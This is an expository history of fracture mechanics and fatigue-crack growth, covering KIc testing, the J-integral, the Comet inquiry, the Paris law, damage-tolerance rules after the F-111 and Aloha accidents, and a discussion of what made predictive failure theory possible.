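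A toughness measured on one thickness of sheet could therefore be quite wrong for another. The lower value, called the plane-strain fracture toughness and written GIc or KIc, did not depend on the specimen's size once the specimen was large enough. Srawley and Brown recommended it as a safe figure for almost any part when better information was lacking. However, a designer who uses it for a thin part may make the part heavier than necessary.

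Thick specimens took a lot of metal and a powerful machine, so researchers wanted to get KIc from thin ones. Boyle, Sullivan and Krafft noticed that the crack in some aluminium sheets made a sudden small jump, then grew slowly as the load increased. Other experimenters had heard the ping of this jump but hadn't considered it important. The value of G at this "pop-in" was almost the same as the value from thick plates.

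Not every metal gave a clear pop-in. Srawley and Brown tested a high-strength steel after heating it for three hours at 600, 800 or 1,000 °F. The specimens heated at 800 °F gave a clear pop-in, those heated at 1,000 °F gave an ambiguous one, and those heated at 600 °F gave no usable result. With another common steel, even fairly thick specimens did not always give a clear result. In 1965 Srawley and Brown still had no satisfactory way to measure KIc in such metals.

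Larger specimens helped, but the size needed rises with the square of the ratio of toughness to yield strength. For a steel that yields at about 2,070 MPa, Srawley and Brown thought a notched round bar less than 0.2 inch across would probably be large enough. A steel that yields at half that stress is usually tougher as well, and might need a bar more than 5 inches across.

By 1970 the committee had a proposed standard for measuring plane-strain toughness. *Review of Developments in Plane Strain Fracture Toughness Testing* (Brown, 1970) collected the experience of laboratories in the United States and England that had tried it. Within two years ASTM and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose code governs boilers and pressure vessels, had adopted the test. ASTM still maintains it as standard E399. Adoption came more than twenty years after Irwin and Orowan corrected Griffith's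 formula, and much of that time went into deciding what counted as a valid measurement.

### Who was unconvinced

Rossmanith, who studied Irwin's private archive over two decades, describes in *The importance of engineering fracture mechanics in structural integrity* a struggle to have fracture mechanics recognised as a field. Part of the opposition came from metallurgists. Cotterell recalls giving a paper at an Australian conference in the 1960s, where one metallurgist's main objection was that Cotterell was not a metallurgist. Brittle fracture had looked like a problem of bad steel, and the usual remedy was better steel.

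There were good reasons for that view. Cotterell concedes that the trouble with structural steel was largely metallurgical, and that steelmakers solved it by lowering the transition temperature. Dally says that Irwin spent years persuading industry to use the new methods, because some branches of engineering had techniques that were not easy to replace. The theory was also hard to follow, because it had changed quickly and its users moved between G and K. Even Srawley and Brown, who were promoting the theory, thought that simple notched-bar tests were more useful for the weaker structural steels.

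One rival method came from Irwin's own laboratory, where metallurgists led by Pellini used the nil-ductility temperature. *Significance of Charpy-V Test Parameters as Criteria for Quenched and Tempered Steels* (Puzak and Lange, 1972) describes how it performed on two air flasks of the same type of high-strength steel. Each had a sharp slit two feet long, cut three quarters of the way through its one-inch wall. Engineers burst both at about 50 °F. The flask with a nil-ductility temperature of 0 °F broke into fragments, and the one with a nil-ductility temperature of −70 °F only split open. Pellini's diagrams correctly predicted both outcomes. Metallurgists with a method like this had little reason to start calculating K.

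Both steels, however, seemed tough in the ordinary Charpy test. They absorbed a great deal of energy, and a proposed rule based on how far the bar bulged would have accepted them at temperatures where they were extremely brittle. Puzak and Lange used fracture mechanics to explain why the rule failed. A stronger steel usually works at a higher stress, so it needs more toughness to tolerate the same crack, and a fixed pass mark does not account for this. By then these metallurgists treated the plane-strain test and their own as two sound methods for different needs.

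### Tougher metals and the J-integral

Irwin knew that K was suitable mainly for strong metals of low toughness. He estimated the length of the yielded zone in a thin plate as

d = (1/π)(K/σ_Y)²,

where σ_Y is the yield strength. In the interior of a thick plate it is about a third of this. With K at 50 MPa√m and a yield strength of 500 MPa, the zone is about 3 mm long in a thin plate, small beside the 20 mm crack in the earlier example. For a mild steel with a toughness of 150 MPa√m and a yield strength of 250 MPa, it would be about 115 mm. Most parts made of such steel would yield right across before K reached the critical value. Irwin extended the method a little by adding half of d to the crack length in the calculation, but this works only while the zone is fairly small.

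Wells suggested measuring how far the crack tip opens before the crack starts to grow, which can be measured even after widespread yielding. In 1968 James Rice, an American engineer, found a more general counterpart to G. He treated the yielding metal as an elastic material with a curved relation between stress and strain. Unlike this imaginary material, a real metal stays stretched when the load comes off, but the two behave almost alike while the load is only increasing.

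Rice's quantity, the J-integral, is a sum along a path Γ that runs around the crack tip from one face to the other:

J = ∫_Γ (W dy − T·(∂u/∂x) ds).

Here W is the strain energy per unit volume, T is the force per unit area across the path, and u is the displacement. The x direction lies along the crack, y lies across it, and s is the distance along the path. The sum is the same for every such path, so an engineer can choose one well away from the tip, where the stresses are easier to calculate, and still learn how severe the conditions at the tip are. J equals the energy released per unit area of new crack, and in an ordinary elastic material it is the same as G.

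Others had already found similar integrals, though Rice apparently didn't know it. Engineers needed his version at the time because regulators and designers were worried about the tough steels in nuclear pressure vessels. Hutchinson, and Rice with Rosengren, then showed that J sets the strength of the stress field near the crack tip in a metal that hardens as it stretches, much as K does in an elastic one. In a 1986 talk, *Comments on Discovery and Invention*, Irwin said that this branch of the subject had become practical in less than ten years.

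J is most reliable for predicting when a crack starts to grow. As the crack advances, the metal behind its tip unloads, and the imaginary elastic material no longer represents the metal well. Cotterell notes that plotting resistance against crack growth then gives different curves for specimens of different sizes, so the results are reliable only for small amounts of growth.

Resistance that increases as the crack grows is also a problem for the simpler theory. In the aircraft alloy that Srawley and Brown discuss, a specimen with a longer starting crack gave a noticeably higher Gc, because the crack could extend further before it became unstable. They recommended measuring the whole curve of resistance against crack growth in such cases, but in 1965 they knew of published curves for only that one alloy.

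One number is not always enough to describe the crack tip. Irwin's 1957 paper included a second number, for a uniform stress parallel to the crack. Griffith had found that a stress in this direction had almost no effect on glass. In metals it can affect how easily the tip yields, and according to Newman (2000), Irwin's attention to it led many researchers to describe fracture with two parameters. The theory also requires an initial crack or sharp notch, and a damaged zone much smaller than the specimen. In concrete that zone can be about a metre long, so K is usable for a large dam but not for a laboratory beam of the same concrete.

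### Money, mathematics and customers

Erdogan judges that nearly all the pieces of the field were in place by the mid-1950s. He gives three reasons why it then grew so fast. The aerospace industry, led by Boeing, was willing to pay for research and to use some of the results in its designs. Specialists in solid mechanics took up the new problems enthusiastically. Federal funding agencies saw the field's importance and supported it.

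Erdogan was one of those specialists, so he may credit his colleagues too generously, but other evidence supports him. Irwin said in his 1986 talk that all the mathematical methods the field needed existed within a few years after the war. In 1950, Green and Sneddon calculated the stresses around a buried elliptical crack using a method about fifty years old, borrowed from work on the flow of liquids and on gravity. *Griffith's Legacy to Alloy Design and Beyond* (2021) links the increase in federal research funding to competition with the Soviet Union in space.

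The industrial customers were probably the hardest of the three to replace. Britain had Sneddon and Wells, and in the early 1950s Rivlin and Thomas independently worked out an energy theory for the tearing of rubber, though according to Cotterell people did not see its wider significance at the time. But the American researchers had customers whose broken parts were made of strong, fairly brittle alloys, the materials for which K worked best.

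## Crack growth and inspection, 1954–2026

Irwin's theory gives the length at which a crack spreads rapidly, but not how much time a shorter crack takes to grow to that length. Wöhler had met this problem when he found fine cracks in cast-steel axles and could only replace the axles. Two airliner crashes in 1954 made the problem urgent, although at first nobody suspected the kind of crack that caused them.

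### The Comet crashes

In May 1952 the Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised at 35,000 feet or higher, about twice the height of other airliners. At that height the air pressure in the cabin was 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than the pressure outside, a difference about 50 percent greater than usual. Every flight stretched the cabin's aluminium skin once and then let it relax.

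On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near the island of Elba while climbing away from Rome, killing all 35 people aboard. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), its last radio message stopped mid-sentence. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet flights while a committee looked for possible causes, including fire, gusts, faulty controls and fatigue in the wings. Engineers modified the aircraft to address each one, and the head of the board that set airworthiness standards wrote that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The committee thought fatigue much less likely in the cabin than in the wings, because the load on a cabin changes far less often. De Havilland's chief designer and chief structural engineer did not suspect the cabin either, since a test section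 had withstood 18,000 pressurisations. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples, also while climbing away from Rome, killing 21 people.

The navy searched for the Elba wreck in water 130 to 180 metres deep with underwater television, which nobody had used for this purpose before. By the end of August it had recovered about 70 percent of the aircraft by weight. Meanwhile, investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, where Griffith had once worked, released wooden models from a balloon and photographed how the pieces fell. They reasoned that if the cabin had burst, some fragments should lie further back along the flight path. Trawlers searched there, and an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof containing two small windows for radio aerials. The first fracture had run through the corners of these windows, and experts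 found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole beside one of them.

The Naples wreck lay under about 1,000 metres of water. The minister told Parliament that the court could not say definitely what caused that crash (Hansard, 1955). A third Comet had broken up in a storm near Calcutta in 1953. An Indian court blamed the storm, and the British inquiry saw no good reason to disagree.

### Three thousand flights in a water tank

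The strongest evidence came from a test on a Comet that had not crashed. Ten days after the Naples accident, the Establishment's director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole cabin under repeated pressure. Engineers put another BOAC Comet, G-ALYU, in a large tank, filled the tank and the cabin with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to imitate each flight. They also bent the wings to imitate gusts. A cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy, and the engineers could see where the split began.

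G-ALYU had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, 3,060 in all, its cabin split from the corner of a window. This happened during one of the occasional checks at a third above normal pressure, but the court thought a few more ordinary cycles would have had the same result. Algae in the water had stained part of the crack, so that part must have been open for several cycles before the cabin split.

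De Havilland had expected the cabin to last about 10,000 flights. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 and the Naples aircraft 900. Tye, the chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft, was not entirely convinced that fatigue was the cause. If 3,000 flights was a fair average life, he thought it improbable that two cabins would fail at around 1,000. Walker, who led the Establishment's work on structures, replied that the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress can vary by a factor of nine or more, while the lives of these three cabins varied by a factor of little more than three. Tye's doubt was reasonable, because one test cannot show whether G-ALYU was a typical cabin or an unusually strong one. The court accepted fatigue because the wreckage pointed to it and the investigators had eliminated the other causes.

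The Press' *Comet Inquiry* (1954) reports that a lawyer for the pilots' association asked Walker what safe life he would have set based on the tank result. Walker answered that he would not have thought the aircraft "worth flying at all".

### Why de Havilland's test misled

British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent stretching, but de Havilland tested to twice the working pressure. Both the company and the Air Registration Board believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue at normal pressure. In 1953, when officials began to propose fatigue tests for cabins, de Havilland pressurised the front section it had already used for these strength tests another 16,000 times. The test ended with a fatigue crack at the corner of a window, but the section had lasted 18,000 cycles in all, which seemed ample for an aircraft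 that needed to last 10,000.

De Havilland had calculated a stress of about 193 MPa near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches of skin. After the tank failure, investigators attached strain gauges close to a corner and estimated 296 MPa at the edge, about two thirds of the alloy's breaking strength. De Havilland objected that if this estimate were right, its own test at double pressure would have produced nearly 600 MPa, well above what the alloy could bear, yet the cabin had not broken.

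The metal at the corner had yielded, stretching permanently instead of carrying the extra stress. When the pressure came off, the skin around it sprang back and squeezed it. In later cycles the pressure had to overcome this squeezing before it could pull on the corner, so the stress there was lower than in a new aircraft. The strength test had therefore made the specimen more resistant to fatigue than the Comets in service, none of which had been through the same treatment.

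*De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, gives this as the main reason for the test section's long life. The court called it at least a partial explanation, noting that the section also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which could have changed the stresses around them. De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the inquiry he had known that an overload might lengthen the life, but had thought the test result left ample margin for this. The court considered that reasonable given what engineers knew then. In 1956 a new British rule required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

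G-ALYP itself had passed a pressure test in November 1953, when engineers raised its cabin to a third above working pressure after repairs to a door. The aircraft broke up about 470 flying hours later. Any crack it had in November was too short to run at the test pressure, but the test did not show how soon such a crack would become dangerous. Alan Wells, a British welding researcher, later applied Irwin's theory to the Comet and concluded that the cabins burst when fatigue cracks reached their critical length. His analysis explained why the cabins burst suddenly, but engineers still needed a way to predict how fast the cracks would grow.

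### The same K, the same growth

In the summer of 1955 Boeing hired Paul Paris, an engineer who had just finished a master's degree, to help make sure that its new 707 airliner would not fail as the Comet had. Paris admits in *A Brief History of the Crack Tip Stress Intensity Factor* that he knew nothing about fracture at the time. He read about 120 papers in his first weeks and thought only Irwin's were reasonable. When a colleague asked whether the energy theory could explain how fatigue cracks grow, Paris thought it could not. He changed his mind in 1957, when he saw Irwin's equations for the stresses at a crack tip.

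In each cycle of loading, the stress intensity factor K rises to a maximum and falls to a minimum. Paris supposed that if two cracks in the same metal go through the same cycle of K, they should grow by the same amount, even if the parts have different shapes and the cracks different lengths. Suo (2014), in *Fatigue*, puts this as "the same K-history, the same crack-tip process". The quantity that turned out to matter most was the range,

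ΔK = K_max − K_min = YΔσ√(πa),

where Δσ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle, a is half the crack's length for a crack through a plate, and Y depends on the geometry.

Paris tested the idea in his doctoral thesis, *The Growth of Cracks Due to Variations in Load* (1962), using measurements by two NASA researchers, McEvily and Illg. They had repeatedly pulled on the ends of cracked aluminium panels that were either 2 or 12 inches wide. When Paris plotted crack growth per cycle against K, both widths gave the same curve. This was encouraging but not decisive, because K rises as the crack gets longer in all these panels, and so would many other quantities.

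Tests in which the load pulled on the two faces of the crack near its middle, instead of on the ends of the panel, were more convincing. Under this loading, K decreases as the crack lengthens because the tips move away from the load. If growth rate simply increased with crack length, these cracks would speed up. But when Paris plotted the measured growth rates against K, they lay in the same band as before.

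He also found that changing the testing speed from 20 to 1,800 cycles a minute made no noticeable difference to the growth rate in one aluminium alloy. In another, a similar change altered the growth rate by a factor of about two, less than the effect of raising the load by 20 percent. The ratio between the highest and lowest load mattered a good deal when he plotted growth against the maximum K, but much less when he used ΔK.

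Plotted with logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line, so the growth rate follows a power law,

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m,

where da/dN is the increase in a per cycle and C and m are constants measured for each material. This became known as the Paris law. Paris found that m was about 4 for his data.

By 1959 Paris and his colleagues had measurements from three independent sources and had written a paper, which he says three leading journals rejected. The story rests on his own account and is hard to check, because he does not name the journals or give their reasons. The work did not appear in print until 1961, which fits. The referees may have doubted that K, an elastic quantity, could describe damage in metal that has yielded. Paris spent several pages of his thesis arguing that it could, because the yielded zone is usually small and K had already worked for sudden fracture.

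### Rival laws that all fitted

Engineers already had several laws of crack growth. In 1953, Head modelled the metal as a network of small elements and concluded that the growth rate is proportional to σ³a^1.5. Frost and Dugdale proposed σ³a in 1958, and Liu later proposed σ²a. Paris's fourth-power law is equivalent to σ⁴a² for a wide plate. If the stress doubles, the growth rate increases fourfold under Liu's law and sixteenfold under Paris's.

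Head had recommended checking his law by plotting 1/√a against the number of cycles, which should give a straight line. Frost and Dugdale, and Liu, recommended plotting the logarithm of a instead. Both methods gave reasonably straight lines with data from single specimens, so researchers could claim to have verified contradictory laws. The growth rate in a single test usually varied by less than a factor of ten, and it is hard to tell one power from another over so short a range. Paris plotted McEvily and Illg's whole series of wide-panel tests on one graph. The slope was close to 4, whereas Liu's law predicted 2 and Head's predicted 3.

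Paris and Erdogan published this comparison in 1963 in *A Critical Analysis of Crack Propagation Laws*. They suggested that a law might need to agree with data from many specimens, over many orders of magnitude of growth rate, to count as valid. This was a much harder test than the earlier laws had faced. It also gave engineers more reason to expect the new law to work on an untested structure, though only within the range of the data.

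### Setting an inspection interval

An engineer can use the law to decide how often to look for cracks. The steel plate from the earlier example has a toughness of 50 MPa√m and a highest stress of 200 MPa, so a crack runs when its half-length reaches about 20 mm. Suppose the stress cycles between 100 and 200 MPa, Y is 1, m is 3, and C is 10⁻¹¹ when growth is in metres and ΔK in MPa√m.

At a half-length of 2 mm, ΔK is about 7.9 MPa√m and the crack advances about 5 nanometres per cycle at each tip, or roughly 20 atoms. At 20 mm, ΔK is about 25 MPa√m and the crack grows some thirty times faster. Adding up the cycles between the two lengths gives

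N = 2/[C(Δσ√π)³] × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a_c) ≈ 550,000,

where a₀ is the starting half-length and a_c the critical one, both in metres.

If inspectors can reliably find a crack with a half-length of 2 mm, inspecting every 275,000 cycles gives them two chances to catch it, though the second may come very late. A crack just too small to find at one inspection will have grown to only 4.6 mm by the next, but by the one after that it will be about to fracture rapidly. A cautious operator would inspect more often, especially since the constants are uncertain.

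Better inspection helps more than tougher steel in this example. If inspectors can find cracks of 1 mm instead of 2 mm, the available time rises by about 60 percent. A tougher steel that doubles the critical length to 40 mm adds only 14 percent, because long cracks grow quickly. Paris pointed out in 1962 that such calculations are very sensitive to the starting length. They are also sensitive to stress, since a 20 percent higher stress range cuts the time by more than 40 percent if the starting and critical lengths stay the same.

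### The F-111 and damage tolerance

The Comet's designers had followed the safe-life approach, in which tests and calculations set the number of flights after which the operator repairs or replaces a part. Boeing designed the 707 to be fail-safe, so that if one part breaks, others can carry its load, and the structure can stop or divert a running crack. The safe-life approach depends on the part being sound to begin with. Paris's thesis cites a study of aircraft components in which more than 90 percent of test failures began at crack-like imperfections or at gouges where parts had rubbed together. Paris concluded that a cautious engineer should treat the whole life of such a component as crack growth.

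In December 1969 an almost new US Air Force F-111 lost a wing in flight and crashed. The high-strength steel fitting on which the wing pivoted had contained a large flaw since manufacture, and inspectors had missed it. The fitting broke after fatigue had extended the flaw only slightly. A fatigue test on a sound fitting could not have revealed this danger.

The Air Force needed to know which of its other F-111s had similar flaws. According to Paris, engineers loaded each aircraft heavily on the ground. An aircraft that survived could not contain a crack long enough to have run under that load. The engineers then calculated how long the largest crack that could remain would take to become dangerous in service, allowing for faster growth in a corrosive environment.

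The steel plate shows how this works. If it survives a test at 300 MPa, no crack in it can have a half-length above

a = (1/π)(50/300)² ≈ 0.009 m,

or about 9 mm. A crack of that size would need roughly 130,000 cycles to reach 20 mm in service, so the plate is safe for that long even if nobody has looked for cracks. The Elba Comet had passed a similar test, but its engineers had no way to make the second calculation.

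The method worked on the F-111, and the Air Force made such calculations a basis for designing all its aircraft. According to Schütz, the accident led to a complete change in the Air Force's structural specifications and to an immense research programme. A 1974 standard required designers to assume that flaws of stated sizes were present from the start, in the worst places. Paris says the FAA soon required the same kind of analysis for commercial aircraft, though its rule for new airliner designs did not come until 1978. The FAA describes this approach, called damage tolerance, as combining features of the safe-life and fail-safe approaches, so that an aircraft can operate safely with the damage that may exist between inspections.

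Other industries adopted similar methods. Under the American code for nuclear pressure vessels, engineers assume a surface flaw a quarter as deep as the wall is thick, and allow for the toughness lost to radiation. Designers of other pressure vessels choose a wall that a crack will grow through before it is long enough to spread suddenly, so that a leak gives warning.

### Many small cracks

In April 1988 about 18 feet of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. A flight attendant died, although Schütz calls the accident near-fatal. The aircraft had made almost 90,000 short flights between the Hawaiian islands, in salty air. The adhesive had failed in a joint between sheets of the skin, and small fatigue cracks had formed at many neighbouring rivet holes along the joint and then joined up. Boeing had designed the fuselage to stop or divert a single running crack, but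 much of the metal in this crack's path was already cracked.

The inspection calculation above assumes a single crack that grows through every length up to the critical one. Suppose instead that the plate has a row of ten cracks, each 10 mm from tip to tip, with their centres 25 mm apart. Each is far below the critical length of 40 mm, but if the strips between them break, they join into a single crack 235 mm long. The plate would then fail without ever having had a crack of 20 or 30 mm for an inspector to find. Neighbouring cracks also raise one another's K as they get closer, so each grows faster than it would alone.

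The accident does not refute the theory, because K still describes what happens at each crack tip. The mistaken assumption was about which cracks were present. To correct it, engineers need to know when an ageing structure is likely to have cracks in many places, which depends on how cracks start as well as how they grow. According to Schütz, the accident prompted renewed research into old and poorly maintained aircraft.

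### Cracks that do not follow the law

The law is unreliable for very short cracks. Cracks no more than a few grains long often grow faster than it predicts from their ΔK, and some grow when a long crack at the same ΔK would not grow at all. One reason is that the yielded zone at the tip may be as large as the crack, so K no longer describes the conditions there. Another is that a short crack may lie within one or two grains, and its growth then depends on how those grains are oriented.

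This seriously limits predictions of a part's whole life. For the steel plate, applying the law from a half-length of 0.1 mm gives a life of about 3.3 million cycles, five sixths of which pass before the crack reaches 2 mm. Most of the calculated life would therefore come from the stage where the law is least reliable. Inspection schedules avoid much of this problem because they start from a crack long enough to find.

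Even long cracks do not always follow a straight line on the graph. Experiments in the mid-1960s showed that fatigue cracks in an aluminium alloy do not grow below a certain ΔK, called the threshold. Later in the decade, Elber found that the faces of a fatigue crack can touch while the load is still pulling on the part, which reduces the range of K acting at the tip. Stretched metal left behind the moving tip helps bring the faces into contact. This contact is one reason a single heavy load can slow a crack for many cycles afterwards, much as de Havilland's overload protected the window corners. It also makes the true threshold hard to measure, and Paris says researchers still dispute it.

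Corrosion can have a much larger effect. American engineers once considered using the titanium alloy 8-1-1 in submarines and a supersonic airliner. Tests at Boeing in the late 1960s showed that in salt water, cracks in this alloy grew under a steady load even when K was less than a fifth of the alloy's fracture toughness. Slightly above that level, they grew more than an inch an hour. Under repeated loads, cracks grew up to 1,000 times faster in salt water than in an inert environment. If the same factor applied throughout the steel example, the 550,000 cycles would fall to 550. K was still useful for comparing salt-water tests, but a growth rate measured in dry air would have been dangerously low for predicting growth in salt water.

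### Constants nobody can derive

More than sixty years after Paris's thesis, engineers still find C and m by testing each material. Liu had tried to derive the exponent m by arguing that growth per cycle should be proportional to the size of the yielded zone. That size is proportional to the square of K, so m should be 2. Paris checked this by dividing the measured growth rates by the size of the zone. If Liu had been right, the ratio would have been constant, but it changed with K. Something besides the load and the size of the yielded zone must therefore affect how fast a crack grows.

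Like Basquin's formula for S–N curves, the Paris law is a power law fitted to measurements. Basquin's constants depend on the shape of the part and on whether it is already cracked, but Paris law constants measured on a simple panel also apply to a crack in a wing or a pipe of the same metal if ΔK, the load ratio and the environment are the same. Similitude justifies using the constants this way, even though nobody has derived them. Suo notes that an engineer can in principle measure the whole growth curve on a single sample, because K changes as the crack lengthens.

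Some researchers are trying to predict fatigue from changes inside the metal before it cracks. In 2022 Tresa Pollock and colleagues reported a link between a metal's fatigue strength, meaning the stress it can survive for a million to a billion cycles, and the way it deforms in the first cycle. UC Santa Barbara's *Foreseeing Failure* explains that the team used high-resolution microscopy to study slip bands, the fine lines that Ewing and Humfrey had seen in 1903. Some of the bands that formed as the metal stretched had disappeared by the end of the cycle. A small fraction remained, and failure occurred at these as many as a billion cycles later. Fatigue strength varied almost linearly with the early slip across very different metals.

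This could save a lot of time, because a test of a billion cycles may take months or years. It is also closer to an explanation than an S–N curve, since it identifies where the damage begins. But the result concerns the strength of uncracked material. An engineer who finds a crack in a wing would still need the Paris law, and a designer of a new part would still have to allow for rivet holes, scratches and corrosion.

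Damage tolerance also depends on inspecting the right part soon enough. In November 2025, an engine and its pylon tore away from a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. Investigators found fatigue cracks in the fitting that attached the pylon to the wing. The aircraft had made about 21,000 flights, and the special detailed inspection of that fitting was not due for thousands more.

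## What made the theory possible

Engineers had collections of broken axles by the 1850s, but only in 1974 did the US Air Force start requiring aircraft designers to assume that cracks were present and allow for their growth. Much had changed in between. Eight things look like plausible conditions for a theory that predicts failures:

1. The field has many failures and survives them.
2. Someone keeps the broken parts and compares them with parts that held.
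3. People know the exposure, so they can turn counts of failures into rates.
4. A laboratory specimen fails in the same way as the real structure.
5. A measurable quantity carries over from the specimen to the structure, as K does for cracks.
6. Laboratories share a test method and get similar results from it.
7. Some body can compel people to hand over evidence and can pay for research over decades.
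8. A customer has to have the number.

American military aircraft had more or less all of these by the 1970s, but some may not have been necessary. At several earlier points, engineers had only some of them, and what they achieved then is a rough test of which ones were necessary.

### When a condition was missing

Griffith developed his theory to explain why scratches did less harm than the calculated stresses implied, not in response to a run of accidents. Some glass bulbs were enough to test it. It seems that someone can find the right theory without many failures, preserved wreckage or known exposure. But Griffith had no way to measure the energy needed for a crack to grow in steel, and no customer was waiting for the result. Engineers largely ignored the theory for thirty years.

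Fatigue researchers after Wöhler had plenty of failures, specimens, public laboratories and customers, but their curves did not include crack length. When researchers finally checked the damage sum under realistic loads, parts often failed after a tenth of the predicted life or less. More data did not make up for the missing crack length. Schütz describes an Australian laboratory that ran fatigue tests on 180 wings from surplus Mustang fighters from 1948 until about 1970. Yet in 1996 he still called the problem of applying specimen results to real components "completely unsolved". He does consider the stress intensity factor, K, an enormous step forward for cracks that have already formed.

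The history therefore supports the transferable quantity more strongly than any other condition on the list. But this is partly true by definition, because having such a quantity is most of what it means to have a predictive theory. It is more useful to ask which of the other conditions help people find one.

The ship investigators had good evidence and strong institutions for years before they had a transferable number. Irwin derived that number, K, from the mathematics of elastic bodies, not from the ships' plates, and its early applications were to acrylic plastic and strong, light alloys. Keeping broken parts and knowing exposure were therefore not necessary for the theory, but they helped the investigators identify brittle steel and cold weather as causes within a few years. Victorian engineers, who mostly had only the broken axles, argued about crystallised iron for about sixty years.

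Researchers do seem to need a specimen that reproduces the failure, but it can be made of a different material from the one that caused the alarm. Laboratories could not make sound ship plate break at low stress until the 1950s, and by then Irwin's colleagues were learning from materials that cracked more easily.

K was discovered before there was a shared test method, so the discovery cannot have required one. But without a shared method, a designer has little reason to trust another laboratory's measurements. Schütz reports that when several laboratories ran nominally identical fatigue tests on specimens from a single batch of metal, the number of cycles before a crack appeared sometimes varied by several orders of magnitude.

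Long-term funding was probably necessary. Irwin had spent about eleven years on brittle fracture at a Navy laboratory by the time he published his 1957 paper, whereas Griffith had moved on to jet engines and nobody took over his work on steel. The power to make manufacturers follow new rules mattered more once the theory existed. According to Schütz, the US Air Force could impose the rules more easily because it had hired leading fracture specialists. European air forces had no experts of that standard and bought fewer aircraft of each type, so they had less influence over their suppliers. Under the new rules, he writes, the US Air Force had only one fatal fatigue accident in 14 million flying hours, even among old aircraft. He gives no earlier rate for comparison, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

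The last condition was a customer that needed the theory. On 13 March 1958 two American B-47 bombers crashed because of fatigue in their wings, and two more failed in the same way within two months. Schütz says these were the only aircraft that could reach the Soviet Union, and the Air Force had to ground all of them until it had replaced the critical parts. Several Polaris rockets burst in pressure tests at about the same time. Bombers and rockets had to be light, so their makers could not solve such problems by adding a lot of metal. German carmakers, by contrast, largely avoided fatigue failures in service through judgement, testing and some calculation, although many of the scientific questions remained open. A carmaker can test many axles to failure before production, so it can manage without a general theory.

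### Disasters, individuals or money

Historians disagree about which of these things drove progress. Henry Petroski, an American engineer who wrote widely on design, held that failure is central to understanding engineering because the first aim of design is to prevent it (Novel Investor's *To Engineer is Human* quotes the passage). On this view, success tempts designers to go further until something breaks and they learn where the limit was. Publishers Weekly's *To Forgive Design* quotes him as saying that failure has defined the limits of everything, "at least temporarily". The Dee bridge fits this view well, since engineers had made girders of its type longer and less conservative until one fell. Schütz says that fatigue failures in service always led to significant efforts and advances.

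In *Object Lessons*, on PaulRand.design, the graphic designer Paul Rand objected that failure is only one incentive among many, including need, chance and curiosity. Rand was writing about the evolution of useful objects, but Griffith's puzzle about scratches is a good example of curiosity. Failures can also teach little. Fatigue caused at least twenty Wellington bombers to crash, but many years passed before anyone could predict how fast a crack grows. *No Success Like Failure*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, observes that the same accidents keep happening even when engineers understand their causes well, and says that Petroski's later book tries to explain why.

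It is also hard to say what would count against Petroski's view. In *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, Bartrip discusses a similar theory by the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who thought that Victorian governments introduced reforms when conditions became intolerable. But any conditions that persisted were, by definition, tolerated. Similarly, whenever failures lead to no progress, a defender of Petroski can reply that the failures were not bad enough. The more specific claim that more deaths bring a faster response can be tested, and the history of British factory boilers does not fit it well. Explosions killed 486 people in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s, but Parliament passed no law on them until 1882.

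Schütz gives more weight to individual engineers, especially Wöhler, Thum and Gassner, who drew practical conclusions that others could use. He also shows how slowly knowledge spread. Wöhler allowed for the scatter in fatigue lives in 1860, researchers first discussed it explicitly in 1927, and some industries were still ignoring it in the 1990s. A 1965 survey of aircraft accidents repeatedly listed a family of aluminium alloys as a cause, although Gassner had described their poor fatigue behaviour in 1941. Because useful results can go unused for decades, it matters who promotes them. Thum was effective at this partly because his former assistants worked at nearly every large German firm.

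But several important steps did not depend on any one person. Irwin and Orowan both corrected Griffith's energy balance, and Palmgren, Langer and Miner each published the same damage sum. In 1939, two American groups independently invented the electrical strain gauge, which measures small deformations. Without Irwin, someone else would probably have arrived at K, though perhaps much later.

The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti, in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), argued that engineers not only apply science but also produce knowledge of their own. One way they do this is by varying one feature of a design at a time and measuring the effect, as two Stanford engineers did with propellers from 1916. Vincenti's account describes Wöhler's tests well, and also the measured constants in the Paris law. It explains less about where K came from. Engineers varied loads and shapes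 for most of a century without finding K, because they lacked the necessary mathematics.

Erdogan attributes the field's growth to aerospace money, readily available mathematics and federal funding, and this explanation accounts best for the timing. Wieghardt had calculated the stress near a crack tip in 1907, but the result was of little use until someone had the reason and the means to develop it. Erdogan's account is partly compatible with Petroski's, because much of the money followed failures. Schütz writes that almost every American expert in fracture mechanics took part in the research programme after the F-111 crash. Disasters seem to have had most effect when they happened to a customer with a large budget. By contrast, most victims of boiler explosions were working-class people, and Bartrip finds that for decades no important group consistently pressed for government intervention.

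### Boilers became safer without the theory

Steam boilers are a good test of whether people needed a theory of fracture to prevent accidents. In the 1820s, people disagreed about why boilers burst. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Others thought that fresh water hitting hot metal turned into steam all at once.

In 1830 the US Treasury agreed to fund experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, estimated to cost about $1,500. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls this the first federal money for private research. One group built a small boiler with glass sides and found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure. They also burst boilers in a quarry outside the city by raising the pressure gradually, although steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise could burst one.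 A second group measured the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures. The experiments also disproved the hydrogen theory. The Institute's reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended inspections and minimum standards, but they gave no way to calculate how large a flaw a boiler could have without bursting.
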